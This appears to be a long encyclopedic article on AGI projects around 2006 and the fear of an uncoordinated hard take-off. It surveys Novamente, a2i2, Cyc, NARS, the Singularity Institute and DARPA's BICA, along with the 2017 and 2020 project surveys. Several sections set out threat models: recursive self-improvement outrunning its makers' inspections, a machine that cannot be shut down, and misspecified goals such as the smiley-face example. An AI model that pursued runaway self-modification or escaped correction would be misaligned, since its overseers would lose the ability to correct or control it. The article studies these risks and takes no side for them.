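# Competing artificial general intelligence projects around 2006 and the risk of an uncoordinated first take-off

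## What was meant by general intelligence and take-off around 2006

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and solve problems across many domains, as a person can. Narrow AI is a program for one kind of task, such as chess or medical diagnosis. Around 2006 all working AI was narrow, and so was nearly all AI research. A few small companies, university groups, non-profits and government programmes were trying to build AGI, each with its own design and timetable. Some observers and some participants feared that a first success would be hard to undo. A machine that could do general intellectual work could also do AI research, including research on its own program. It might then go from roughly human ability to far greater ability, a change called take-off, before its makers could find and correct their mistakes.

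### Why most researchers worked on narrow AI

AI research originally aimed at general intelligence, but a series of disappointments led most of the field to give up that aim. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, tell this history from the perspective of the minority who kept it. The General Problem Solver, one of the earliest ambitious programs, broke a goal such as solving a puzzle into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and some number puzzles, but it learned nothing from them, and its method was too rigid for messier problems. In the mid-1980s, Doug Lenat's Cyc project set out to encode all human common sense by hand as statements of formal logic. The job proved enormous, and Cyc became a useful database with a specialised reasoning program attached. Japan's Fifth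 Generation project tried to combine all the pieces of intelligence in one national effort and failed.

By the mid-2000s, work on AGI had, in the two authors' words, "a bit of a bad reputation", and was treated like an attempt to build a perpetual motion machine. They thought the comparison unfair because no known science rules out AGI, whereas well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion. They also thought the field had learned the wrong lesson from Japan's Fifth Generation project. In their view, the project failed because its engineers had no theory of the mind to work from, but other researchers concluded that any attempt to build a complete, integrated mind was a mistake.

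The main disagreement was over whether solving vision, planning, language and other problems separately would bring general intelligence closer. Most researchers assumed it would. Pennachin and Goertzel agreed only in part, arguing that the best way to build one faculty alone is often very different from the best way to build it inside a whole mind. Their main practical evidence came from their own system, Novamente, where they had to reinvent most ideas borrowed from other branches of AI before the ideas would fit together. This evidence is weak, because Novamente was unfinished and their company depended on it. They also acknowledged that no approach to AGI had "proved itself successful", and that the designs in their book contradicted one another so much that many of the contributors had to be seriously wrong.

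They thought an AGI should be able to solve problems without being restricted to one domain, in the same sense that a human can. It should probably be especially efficient in some domains, as people are with faces and speech, and use its general and special abilities together. It should also learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and get better at new kinds of problem with experience. Their short definition of intelligence was the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. A machine could meet this definition without resembling a person, but a chess program doesn't meet it because the chessboard is such a simple and predictable environment.

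One branch of this work defined intelligence mathematically, as maximising some quantity through behaviour in a changing environment. Marcus Hutter, a theorist of computation, described a procedure, AIXI, that does this for any such quantity, given infinite memory and infinite speed. A bounded version, AIXItl, searches all programs up to length *l* and running time *t* and runs the one with the highest expected value. It does at least as well as any other program within those limits, up to constant factors, but the constants are very large. There are 2^*l* binary programs of length *l*, so a length of only 100 bits already gives about 10^30 candidates. Pennachin and Goertzel concluded that, for anyone who accepts this kind of definition, building AGI is a problem of reducing the time and memory required. The result is encouraging in principle but of little use to a programmer, because it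 does not show how hard that problem is, or whether solving it would take one good idea or a thousand.

### A workshop and two books

The people who still wanted to build a general mind worked in different traditions, from logic to artificial evolution, and had few places to meet. Goertzel and Pennachin collected twelve chapters by such researchers in a Springer volume, *Artificial General Intelligence*, and used the title to name this work and distinguish it from ordinary AI. The book is dated 2007 and the first copies appeared at the end of November 2006, but its contributors wrote most of it in 2002 and 2003. It therefore shows the field as it was a few years earlier, with some mathematics for computers of near-infinite power, some theories of intelligence, and a number of designs at an early stage.

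In May 2006 the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, a small body in Maryland with which both editors were affiliated, held a workshop in nearby Bethesda. Bruce Klein was the main organiser. Goertzel and Pei Wang, the designer of a rival system, then edited a second book from the speakers' contributions. By then there were enough detailed designs for one chapter to compare four of them. Goertzel wrote that the "AGI Winter" was thawing. Plans had become more detailed, and researchers had run more experiments on parts of systems. Nobody at the workshop had a program with anything like human general intelligence, and Goertzel found it hard to judge how near one was.

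### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a system improving its own design, with each improvement making the next easier. The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician Irving John Good (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would be better designers in turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

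*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces a version of the intelligence explosion idea to an earlier text by Good, from 1959, and quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting thinking machines to surpass people before long and take control.

Good was hopeful about such a machine, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early. He called it the last invention people would ever have to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell its makers how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the docility condition in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would no more be a human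 tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good's argument starts with a machine already far more intelligent than any person, so it doesn't explain how a program could reach that level. It also leaves open how quickly machines would improve after that, because better designers produce better designs, but each gain might be harder to find than the last.

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit, in July 2000. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, its declared purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It therefore aimed to build AGI as well as warn about it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) centres its picture of the future on a "seed AI", a system designed from the start for self-improvement. In this picture, programmers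 write a program that can analyse and change its own code. The program finds a change that makes it better at several tasks, including finding further changes. The new version then finds improvements that the old version could not have found, and the process repeats.

For safety planning, Yudkowsky assumed that a take-off could begin in a system with no general intelligence, a much lower threshold than Good's. If that is right, a take-off does not require a machine that already outdoes every scientist, and a small group with the right program might start one.

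His example of a first attempt was Eurisko, another program by Doug Lenat. Eurisko consisted mostly of rules of thumb written as small pieces of code. Some of these rules cut up, altered and recombined other rules, including the ones that did the altering. For example, Eurisko could turn "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". When a new rule crashed, Eurisko discarded it and kept running. It had no general intelligence and did not lead to an intelligence explosion. The Springer volume included a related but more formal design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, which can in principle prove that a change to its own code would improve its performance and then make the change. Neither Eurisko nor the Gödel Machine is evidence that self-improvement continues once it has begun.

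Whether it keeps going is the central question, and a comparison with nuclear fission makes it easier to state. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set AI apart from other technologies because a tall enough skyscraper does not start doing its own engineering. He went on to compare self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. There the quantity that mattered was the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that one improvement makes possible. The total that follows from a single improvement, counting the first, is

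1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

For *k* below 1, this sum is 1/(1 − *k*). At *k* = 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,667 in all before the process dies out, but at *k* = 1.0006 it does not die out. Because such a small difference in the system changes the result so much, builders who add to it slowly and steadily may notice little until *k* passes 1.

The formula holds only while *k* stays constant. In a reactor, *k* can stay constant for a long while because there is plenty of uranium. In software, the easy improvements may come first, and *k* would then fall as the program gets better. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's later post *What I Think, If Not Why* objected similarly that a system's ability to improve itself does not by itself guarantee a cascade of improvements. Nobody in 2006 had measured *k* for any AI system, so the comparison shows how a sudden take-off could happen but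 not how likely it is.

### Hard and soft take-off

A take-off is hard if it lasts days to months, and soft if it lasts years or decades. As an example of a hard take-off, suppose that a program becomes as good at AI research as its makers, and that its first rewrite of itself takes ten days. If each new version needs half the time of the one before, the rewrites take 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … days, which adds up to less than twenty days however many there are. Physical limits would end the series at some point, but makers who had planned to inspect a new version every month would have no chance to make a second inspection before the rewrites were finished.

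For a soft take-off, suppose instead that every new version needs new chips and new real-world experiments, which take two years however clever the designer is. Ten versions then take twenty years, which gives people time to study each one, argue about it, pass laws, and copy what worked.

Writers differed on where to draw the line between a hard and a soft take-off. Yudkowsky put a hard take-off at "weeks or hours" in one table of his 2001 book and at days or hours in its glossary, and he counted months as slow. He gave two reasons for planning around a hard take-off, the first of which was engineering caution. The owner of a toll bridge should assume few cars when estimating revenue, but its engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Similarly, a safety method that works in a hard take-off should also work in a soft one. His second reason was that he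 thought a very rapid take-off was the most likely outcome, because an AI could improve itself and add hardware, and because transistors are faster than neurons. The bridge argument is a good reason to prepare for a hard take-off, but it is not evidence that one will happen.

### Friendly AI

Friendly AI was the Singularity Institute's name for an AI whose goals stay good for people as it improves itself. Yudkowsky used the capitalised term for both the techniques and the machine they would produce. The institute's critics took the idea seriously, and so did Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself and wrote a warm endorsement for the front of the 2001 book.

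Making a machine better at reaching goals does not settle what its goals are, so getting the goals right is a separate task. A superintelligent machine could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it would also need a goal that the cheesecake served. Likewise, the fact that such a machine could cure diseases or wipe out humanity does not mean that it will. Better computers let researchers build AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works, but they do not help in any obvious way with getting its goals right.

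Yudkowsky loosely divided the ways an attempt to build a beneficial AI could fail into two groups. In a philosophical failure, the programmers build the wrong thing, so even a working machine helps nobody. His example was an AI ordered to bring about its programmer's favourite political system, which the AI would keep doing even after learning that the system makes people miserable. In a technical failure, the code doesn't do what its programmers think it does. His example was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then to have human happiness as their basic value. A weak machine of this kind would please its makers by doing useful things. A far stronger one might score higher by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, if its recogniser could not tell them from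 real ones.

He supported this with a story, which he admitted might be apocryphal, about an army neural network that seemed to detect hidden tanks but had only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard replied that the comparison does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, meaning training by reward, which was the method he had in mind. By then he had also revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. The exchange did not settle whether such correction still works once the machine is much cleverer than the people correcting it, which was the case that worried the institute.

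A common objection at the time was that Friendly AI is impossible because a clever enough machine could rewrite any constraint in its own code. Yudkowsky answered that being able to change one's motives is different from having a motive to change them. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people should not die. This answers the charge of impossibility but does not protect against a rewrite that changes the machine's goals by accident. For that problem, he could only suggest research into formal proof of the kind that engineers use to check computer chips.

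Yudkowsky divided the task of building Friendly AI into three parts: making the right decisions, learning what the right decisions are, and building a system that wants to learn them. He thought the learning problem was probably the hardest in absolute terms, but any project must solve it in its general form to build a machine clever enough to be dangerous. Only the last part is specific to Friendly AI. A project that aims at Friendly AI therefore has to do everything its competitors do and this as well, under worse conditions. The goals must survive drastic changes in the machine's design, and nobody can count on being able to shut it down. The first version to pass human level must contain no error that its makers cannot recover from, whereas ordinary software becomes reliable through years of failures and repairs. These conditions all come from the assumption of a hard take-off, and they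 relax considerably in a soft one.

The extra work is where the existence of several projects begins to matter, since a group that skips it can expect to finish sooner. The worry of 2006 can be put as a chain of four claims:

1. Several groups are trying to build AGI.
2. They have reasons to hurry.
3. The first of them to take off may settle the outcome for everyone.
4. Nobody coordinates them.

In 2006, anyone could check who was trying to build general intelligence, what motivated them, and whether they had any agreement with one another. The claim that the first take-off may settle the outcome was a forecast that depended heavily on the take-off being hard. Without that claim, the others describe an ordinary race to release a new technology, in which the losers can still correct the winner's mistakes.

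## Who was trying to build general intelligence around 2006

Several groups were trying to build AGI around 2006, but it is hard to say how many because nobody made a systematic count until 2017. The best evidence from the period is a few lists, mostly by people with projects of their own, and the papers in which groups described their designs. Together these sources cover one or two dozen projects. Few had got beyond a partial design, and the groups disagreed even about how a machine should acquire knowledge.

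### Private firms and three rival designs

The oldest private project was Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984 and his company, Cycorp of Austin, Texas, still ran. Cycorp's encoders typed common knowledge in CycL, a version of predicate logic, whose statements are either true or false and can apply to every object of a kind at once. For example, an encoder might enter that every dog is an animal and that every animal needs food. If an encoder also entered that Fido is a dog, Cyc could work out that Fido needs food, although nobody had typed that in. Cyc had several programs for this kind of reasoning, some of them specialised for questions about space or time.

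Cycorp's staff regarded this hand-encoding as the largest part of building AGI, and the company had a large group of trained encoders doing it. The method has the advantage that anyone can trace a conclusion back to the statements it came from. But Pennachin and Goertzel thought this kind of knowledge was only a small part of what a mind needs. Ordinary formal logic has no natural way to handle uncertainty or to give more weight to claims with more evidence. It also gives a program no way to choose which of the huge number of valid inferences to make next. By the mid-2000s Cycorp had no systematic programme for building an independent, creative mind. A side project called CognitiveCyc had recently begun to push Cyc in that direction, so whether Cycorp counts as an AGI project in 2006 depends largely on how seriously one takes that project.

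Novamente, the system that Goertzel and Pennachin were building, grew out of an earlier one at Webmind Inc., which lasted from 1997 to 2001. Its designers thought that each tradition in AI had captured some aspect of the mind, and they wanted to combine the traditions in one program. They thought the methods were too different for it to work to build each as a separate module and connect them. Novamente therefore kept its knowledge in one network of nodes and links with numbers attached, and about two dozen processes worked on it. Roughly a quarter of these processes were kinds of logical reasoning. Others came from neural networks, reinforcement learning, and evolutionary programming, which makes many variants of a program, keeps the best and recombines them.

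Reasoning with numbers works differently from reasoning in Cyc. Suppose that 90% of the animals in a street are dogs, that 80% of dogs bark at strangers, and that 30% of other animals make some noise at strangers too. If living in that street makes no further difference, the share of animals there that make a noise at strangers is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

Novamente's uncertain-logic rules used the numbers on some nodes and links to calculate numbers for others, and the system could revise a conclusion when new information came in. *AGI*, an online list of projects marked as last updated in 2009, describes two difficulties with such reasoning, although its compiler strongly favoured Goertzel's approach. Since nothing is ever strictly true or false, the number of possible inferences explodes, and a program needs a good way to choose among them. The uncertainties also build up, so after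 a few steps the answer may be worthless.

Goertzel and Pennachin had programmed about a quarter of their design, in C++ for clusters of Linux machines. A start-up called Biomind was already using the unfinished program to analyse data on genes and proteins. The two planned to finish the engineering first and then teach the system by interacting with it. This order made the project hard for outsiders to judge, because nobody could test its central claim, that the parts together would do what no part could do alone, until most of the parts existed.

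Peter Voss founded Adaptive A.I. Inc., known as a2i2, in 2001. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) argued that the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills, however little a system starts with. He therefore did not want to build a database of facts or hand-coded skills into his program. The program took data from real or simulated sensors and encoded it as lists of numbers, with one number for each feature. It stored these patterns in a network that changed its own structure as it learned.

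As a simplified example of how the program stores patterns, suppose it records only size and brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and has already stored a pattern at (0.60, 0.30). A new object at (0.64, 0.28) is close enough to count as the same thing, so the program moves the stored pattern slightly towards it, which Voss called "nudging". An object at (0.10, 0.90) is too far away, so the program stores a new pattern. It later deletes patterns that prove unimportant. It also links patterns that occur close together in time or space, so that recognising one makes it readier to recognise the other. It learns actions from a teacher or by random exploration, and feedback strengthens or weakens the link between a situation and a response.

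Voss first aimed to build a system with the abilities of an animal. He expected language and abstract thought to need only modest additions after that, because the genetic and evolutionary distance between people and other higher animals is small. He called work on them at this stage "a costly sideshow". His prototype ran on a single PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory, and could handle several complex patterns a second with over a million stored features. One proposed test was a "sight assistant" that would learn spoken commands for moving a simulated eye and learn to name at least a hundred objects. Voss planned for the system to eventually understand its own design well enough to improve itself recursively.

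The step from animal to human ability was the weakest in this plan. Voss acknowledged that his claim about this step was controversial, and a program that recognised a hundred objects would have done little to support that claim. He also kept some of the algorithms secret as company property, which made his results harder to check.

The three designs differed in how they would learn, for example, that stoves burn people. At Cycorp, a person would type in the fact. The a2i2 system would have to encounter a stove, probably a simulated one, and associate touching it with negative feedback. Novamente's designers also wanted their system to form such beliefs from experience, but it could then reason about them with explicit logic, which Voss had put off.

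A fourth firm, Jeffrey Hawkins's Numenta, was commercialising hierarchical temporal memory, a learning method modelled on the brain's cortex. Hawkins had earlier founded the handheld-computer maker Palm Computing.

### University groups

Several of the university projects were as much theories of human psychology as attempts to build a machine. Allen Newell started Soar as a step towards a "unified theory of cognition", in which thinking consists of solving problems with rules of thumb. John Laird of the University of Michigan later led it. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that Soar had once seemed to be aiming for human-level AGI, but had since become only a tool for experiments on limited tasks. ACT-R, John Anderson's project at Carnegie Mellon University, makes more use of probability than Soar. They wrote that it was excellent for modelling how people perform fairly narrow tasks, but that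 many researchers doubted it could support creative thought on a large scale. The number of AGI projects therefore depends on whether projects of this kind are counted.

Other groups stated a broader aim or built more complete agents. Nick Cassimatis intended Polyscheme to reach human-level AI and published papers about it, but no source code. Stan Franklin's LIDA, at the University of Memphis, followed a psychological theory in which many processes compete for a shared "global workspace". *AGI* described it as an agent built for the US Navy that communicated by email and answered only the question of what to do next. Stuart Shapiro's group at the State University of New York at Buffalo had SNePS, a system for representing knowledge, reasoning with it and acting on it.

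Pei Wang based NARS, later at Temple University in Philadelphia, on his own definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited computing power, can receive a new task at any moment, and has to guess when it cannot be certain. NARS gives each statement two numbers, one for how strongly the evidence supports it and one for how much confidence that evidence deserves. One white swan and a hundred white swans both fully support the statement that swans are white, but a hundred justify far more confidence.

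Wang's definition conflicts with the mathematical work of Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland. Hutter's ideal problem-solver, AIXI, needs infinite computing power, so it is not intelligent by Wang's standard. Pennachin and Goertzel proposed separating intelligence from efficient intelligence. In their example, a program that scores 500 on some machine IQ test while running on 5,000 computers is more intelligent than one that scores 100 on a single computer, but its efficient intelligence is lower, at 0.1 points per computer compared with 100.

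The practical side of the Swiss work was Schmidhuber's OOPS. Like AIXItl within its limits, OOPS considers all possible programs, but it alternates between them. It gives each program a probability according to its estimated value, picks one, runs a single step of it, and picks again, so short, effective programs can prevail fairly early. It also keeps its solutions to old problems and can reuse them in new ones. OOPS solved the Towers of Hanoi, a good result for a method that began as pure theory. Moving from such puzzles to human-level problems would still have been an enormous step, as it would for every other design of the time.

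### The Singularity Institute

The non-profit Singularity Institute had thought more than most about what a successful AGI might do, but it was a long way from having one. Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2007 Springer volume described a design called deliberative general intelligence, which had five levels. The lowest level was code, which played the part of neurons. The next levels were senses, concepts abstracted from experience, and thoughts built from concepts. The highest was deliberation, a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts or plans. Yudkowsky regarded deliberation as the core of intelligence.

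Yudkowsky's design was still conceptual, with no program that anyone could test. It was a theory of how minds are organised, developed with self-improvement in mind. He argued that designs too close to the human brain might be unable to use the advantages of software.

### Public programmes and large companies

The US Department of Defense funded related work through its research agency, DARPA. According to Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, the agency began the first phase of its Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) programme in October 2005 and expected it to run until November 2006. Fifteen universities and companies took part, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Michigan and Numenta. Their task was to develop theories of human thought, match mental functions to parts of the brain, or design software on that basis. For a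 second phase, DARPA planned to invite teams to build and test more complete models within four to five years.

The participants did not agree on what BICA was for. David Gunning, who managed it, wanted systems that were very good at specific applications and could carry knowledge from one situation to a similar one. He said its goal was not to build general systems that think like people. Randall O'Reilly of the University of Colorado, who led one of the teams, said the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem", after which machines could do virtually anything people do. He expected this to take a long time and happen in small steps, which would leave people time to adjust. Mark Gluck of Rutgers University hoped for machines that could replace soldiers in many battlefield situations.

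Gunning ran the programme, so his account is the better guide to what DARPA was funding. But O'Reilly's remark shows that public money for limited applications could also support researchers with a much larger aim. O'Reilly's team already had models of three brain areas and was joining them into a single system. One of the models could recognise a hundred everyday objects at different sizes and angles.

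BICA's approach also put its researchers at odds with Voss, although both sides argued from the history of flight. Richard Granger of the University of California, Irvine, said that flying machines use the same aerodynamic principles as flying animals, so engineers should look for the principles of intelligence in brains. Voss answered this kind of argument in his own paper, saying that building an aeroplane is much easier than reverse-engineering a bird.

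Google and IBM had far more money and computing power than any of the small projects. In February 2007, Google co-founder Larry Page told a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that some people at Google were trying to build AI on a large scale. He may have meant a general mind, but the remark could also describe work on a better search engine. *AGI* classified IBM's question-answering system Watson among projects that aimed at "AGI in full generality", describing it only as "Proprietary", but IBM had built Watson to answer quiz questions.

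Later researchers found little AGI work at IBM or Google outside DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) classed IBM's Cognitive Computing Project as hardware that might be useful for AGI. It concluded that Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, had done some AGI work with DeepMind but concentrated on narrow AI.

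### How the projects compare

Almost no staff numbers or budgets are recorded for 2006. Fitzgerald and colleagues estimated project sizes in 2020 and checked which projects were still active then.

| Project and owner | Method | Size | Openness | Stated concern with safety | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novamente (private firm) | Many methods working on one network | | Design published in outline | Goertzel endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 | Goertzel was leading OpenCog and SingularityNET in 2020 |
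| a2i2 (private firm) | Self-organising learning network | Small to medium in 2020, about 5–15 staff | Some algorithms secret | Voss spoke of "risks and dangers" in 2015 | Continued as AGi3, with a commercial assistant called Aigo in 2020 |
| Cyc (Cycorp, private firm) | Hand-entered facts and logic | "Large group" of encoders, number unknown | Code on request in 2020 | | Active in 2020 |
| Hierarchical temporal memory (Numenta, private firm) | Learning modelled on the cortex | | | | Active in 2020 |
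| NARS (Pei Wang) | Logic for limited knowledge and resources | | Open source | Some by 2020 | Active in 2020 |
| LIDA (University of Memphis) | Global workspace | | Code on request in 2020 | | Active in 2020 |
| Soar (University of Michigan) | Problem-solving with rules of thumb | | | | Active in 2020, with a spin-off company |
| ACT-R (Carnegie Mellon) | Model of human thought | Medium in 2020, about 15–30 staff | Open source in 2020 | None found in 2020 | Active in 2020 |
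| Polyscheme (Nick Cassimatis) | Framework for human-level AI | | Papers but no code | | |
| SNePS (Buffalo) | Knowledge representation and reasoning | | | | Inactive by 2020, after its leaders retired |
| AIXI (Marcus Hutter) | Mathematical theory of ideal behaviour | Small in 2020, about 5 staff or fewer | Theory published, code online by 2020 | None found in 2020 | Active in 2020, with Hutter on leave at DeepMind |
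| Gödel Machine and OOPS (Jürgen Schmidhuber) | Proof-based self-modification and program search | | Theory published | | Schmidhuber was leading a company, NNAISENSE, in 2020 |
| Singularity Institute (non-profit) | Five-level design, not built | | Design published | Central aim | Renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; worked on safety in 2020 |
| BICA (DARPA) | Models based on psychology and neuroscience | 15 institutions in 2006 | | | |

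Most of these projects lasted a long time without growing large. Fitzgerald and colleagues named every project they judged to be above medium size, which begins at roughly 30 full-time staff, and none of the 2006 projects in the table was among them. Survival is weak evidence of progress, though, because they counted a project as active if it had published any visible update in the previous three years.

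### What the lists of the time missed

Pennachin and Goertzel judged that no approach had yet produced AGI, though several had proved useful for narrow tasks. They gave their own approach "an excellent chance", while admitting that researchers had a poor record of judging their own projects. They also acknowledged that AGI might come from methods unrelated to the ones they described. The largest gap in their survey turned out to be the work that led to today's most capable systems, large neural networks trained by back-propagation.

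A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. In back-propagation, a training program compares the network's output with the desired output and works backwards to find how much each connection contributed to the error. It then adjusts the strength of each connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with more examples. "Deep learning" is the usual name for this kind of training in networks with many layers.

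The two authors discussed several neural-network approaches, namely Stephen Grossberg's detailed models of brain regions, Paul Werbos's work on networks with feedback loops, a2i2, and Hugo de Garis's plan to evolve neural circuits and assemble them into a mind. But they thought this tradition had produced relatively few direct attempts at AGI, and their sixty references include nothing by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun or Yoshua Bengio, the researchers now most closely associated with deep learning. The later *AGI* list of twelve projects that aimed at a complete general intelligence doesn't include a deep-learning group either.

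Voss thought back-propagation was a distraction. He complained that neural-network research focused overwhelmingly on it and neglected systems that learn incrementally on their own. Many AI systems, he wrote, do all their learning in one batch from data that people have chosen, and cannot adapt afterwards without retraining. Large language models still learn largely this way, with most of their learning done before release, yet they have become far more general than any system on the lists of 2006.

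Both lists selected projects by their declared aim, which probably explains the gap. In 2006 most neural-network researchers were working on narrow problems such as recognising handwriting, and did not say that they were building a general mind. Several groups were indeed trying to build AGI, but someone who used the lists to decide which groups to watch would have missed the people whose methods led to the most capable systems.

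### The first systematic counts

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to identify every active project. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the survey, Baum searched eleven technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists of projects, and the web. He then classified each project by type of institution, country, size, goals, military connections, attention to safety, and whether it published its code.

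Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries, most of them at universities or companies. The stated goal of academic projects tended to be advancing knowledge, while that of corporate projects tended to be benefiting humanity. The corporate projects were also more likely to work on safety. The largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, and the Human Brain Project, a European academic consortium.

Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries. The increase looks like rapid growth, but nearly all of it came from better searching. They had added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and had taken suggestions from readers of the first survey. Of the 39 projects that were new to the list, 24 had already been active in 2017. Adding those, and one more that had since stopped, gives a corrected figure for 2017:

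45 + 24 + 1 = 70

Between 2017 and 2020, 13 of those 70 projects became inactive and 15 new ones appeared. The old search methods would also have shown little growth. Of the 45 original projects, 33 were still active in 2020, and the old methods would have found only 13 of the 39 additions, for a total of 46, one more than in 2017.

Fitzgerald and colleagues put 53 of the 72 projects in their two smallest size classes, which go up to about 15 full-time staff. Some were one person's hobby. Only four were large, with 50 or more staff: DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate the brain. Private companies owned 39 projects at least in part, and universities 15. Nine had identifiable military connections, mostly through funding for basic research, but there was no sign in the public record of a military project to build AGI for major strategic purposes.

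Eighteen projects were working on safety. Another 12 acknowledged the issue but had no dedicated work on it, and four dismissed it. The researchers could not find a position for the remaining 38. Some of these groups may have worked on safety privately, so the count may overstate the neglect.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also found many links between projects. People moved from one to another, and some projects shared code or a parent organisation. DeepMind and OpenAI, for example, were working together on safety research. The researchers took these links as a sign of a community with common goals, and doubted that the projects were simply competing. However, the small companies added by their wider search had fewer links and mostly kept their code private, which weakened the evidence that the field was cooperative.

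Both surveys relied on published information, and Fitzgerald and colleagues searched mainly in English, so the surveys could have missed secret projects and projects described only in other languages. The 2020 survey found six projects that had been active in 2017 but not publicly visible, so a similar number may have been hidden in 2020. Other errors inflate the count, since a project that had shut down in 2019 still counted as active in 2020. The information on goals is also unreliable. Only three projects had profit as a stated goal, although 45 were at for-profit companies.

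A more serious limitation was that Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. They did this because there were too many such groups to examine individually and researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. They included DeepMind and OpenAI, which had declared that aim, but left out Amazon, Apple and Alibaba because a careful search found no AGI project at any of them. They warned that their overall picture of AGI projects would look substantially different if deep learning could lead to AGI.

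A wider search raised the count of projects for 2017 by more than half, and most of the projects it added were small companies. The people who compiled the 2006 lists did not have comparable search tools, so they probably missed small companies too, though how many is unknown.

### The frontier in late 2026

In late 2026 the most capable systems come from a few large developers. Artificial Analysis, which combines many test results into one index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first in September 2026, with a score of 58. Earlier that month, *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* had scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 each. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and at first restricted access to it, according to a 9to5Google report from that day. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also develop large models.

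Chinese companies lead among models that anyone can download and run. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* covered a new model from the electronics maker Xiaomi. Xiaomi says the model scored 46.3 on the same index, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44.

Of these developers, only Google and Meta, then called Facebook, existed in 2006. None of the small projects of that time is at the frontier today, but some of the people around them helped create it. Shane Legg, whom Pennachin and Goertzel thanked for reviewing their book, later co-founded DeepMind. Lukasz Kaiser, who wrote the book's chapter on program search, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

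## What moved projects to start and to hurry

Around 2006, most AI researchers thought AGI was impossible or far off, and almost nobody would fund it. Those who tried to build it anyway gave reasons including profit, scientific ambition, the hope of cures and wealth, and the fear that someone less careful would build it first. Not all of these motives led to haste, and for most projects the lack of money slowed the work more than any motive sped it up.

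### Profit, and customers who wanted something else

Private firms had the clearest commercial motive. Voss, who ran the start-up a2i2, wrote in 2002 of an "inexhaustible demand" for computer systems that could help people with complex tasks. Software companies met this demand by writing a separate program for each job, which was slow and expensive, and the programs failed when conditions changed. A machine that could learn each job itself would make most of that programming unnecessary. Voss therefore wanted a "fast-track" to AGI. He also kept some of his algorithms secret for commercial reasons.

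A firm that needs income can drift away from AGI. Voss warned that commercial considerations sometimes "hijack a project's direction", and he planned to keep commercial work separate from his prototypes.

Goertzel's firm had this difficulty. In *The Role of AGI in Cybernetic Immortality*, a talk published in Terasem Movement's *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, Goertzel (2007) described Novamente as a "spare-time background project since 2001", on which three people had only recently begun to work full time. The company earned money by using parts of the system for customers such as the US National Institutes of Health and the US Army's Intelligence and Security Command. These customers wanted fairly simple tools for finding patterns in data or analysing language, and none had wanted to pay for a system that could understand itself.

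An unsigned profile, *Ben Goertzel* (2008), reports that Novamente had more than twenty staff and that its present and past clients included the defence contractors Northrop Grumman and CACI. It also describes the company's virtual agents as "powered by Artificial General Intelligence technology". This was generous, since Novamente was far from having AGI, and it suggests how a firm selling narrow products could be tempted to exaggerate its progress.

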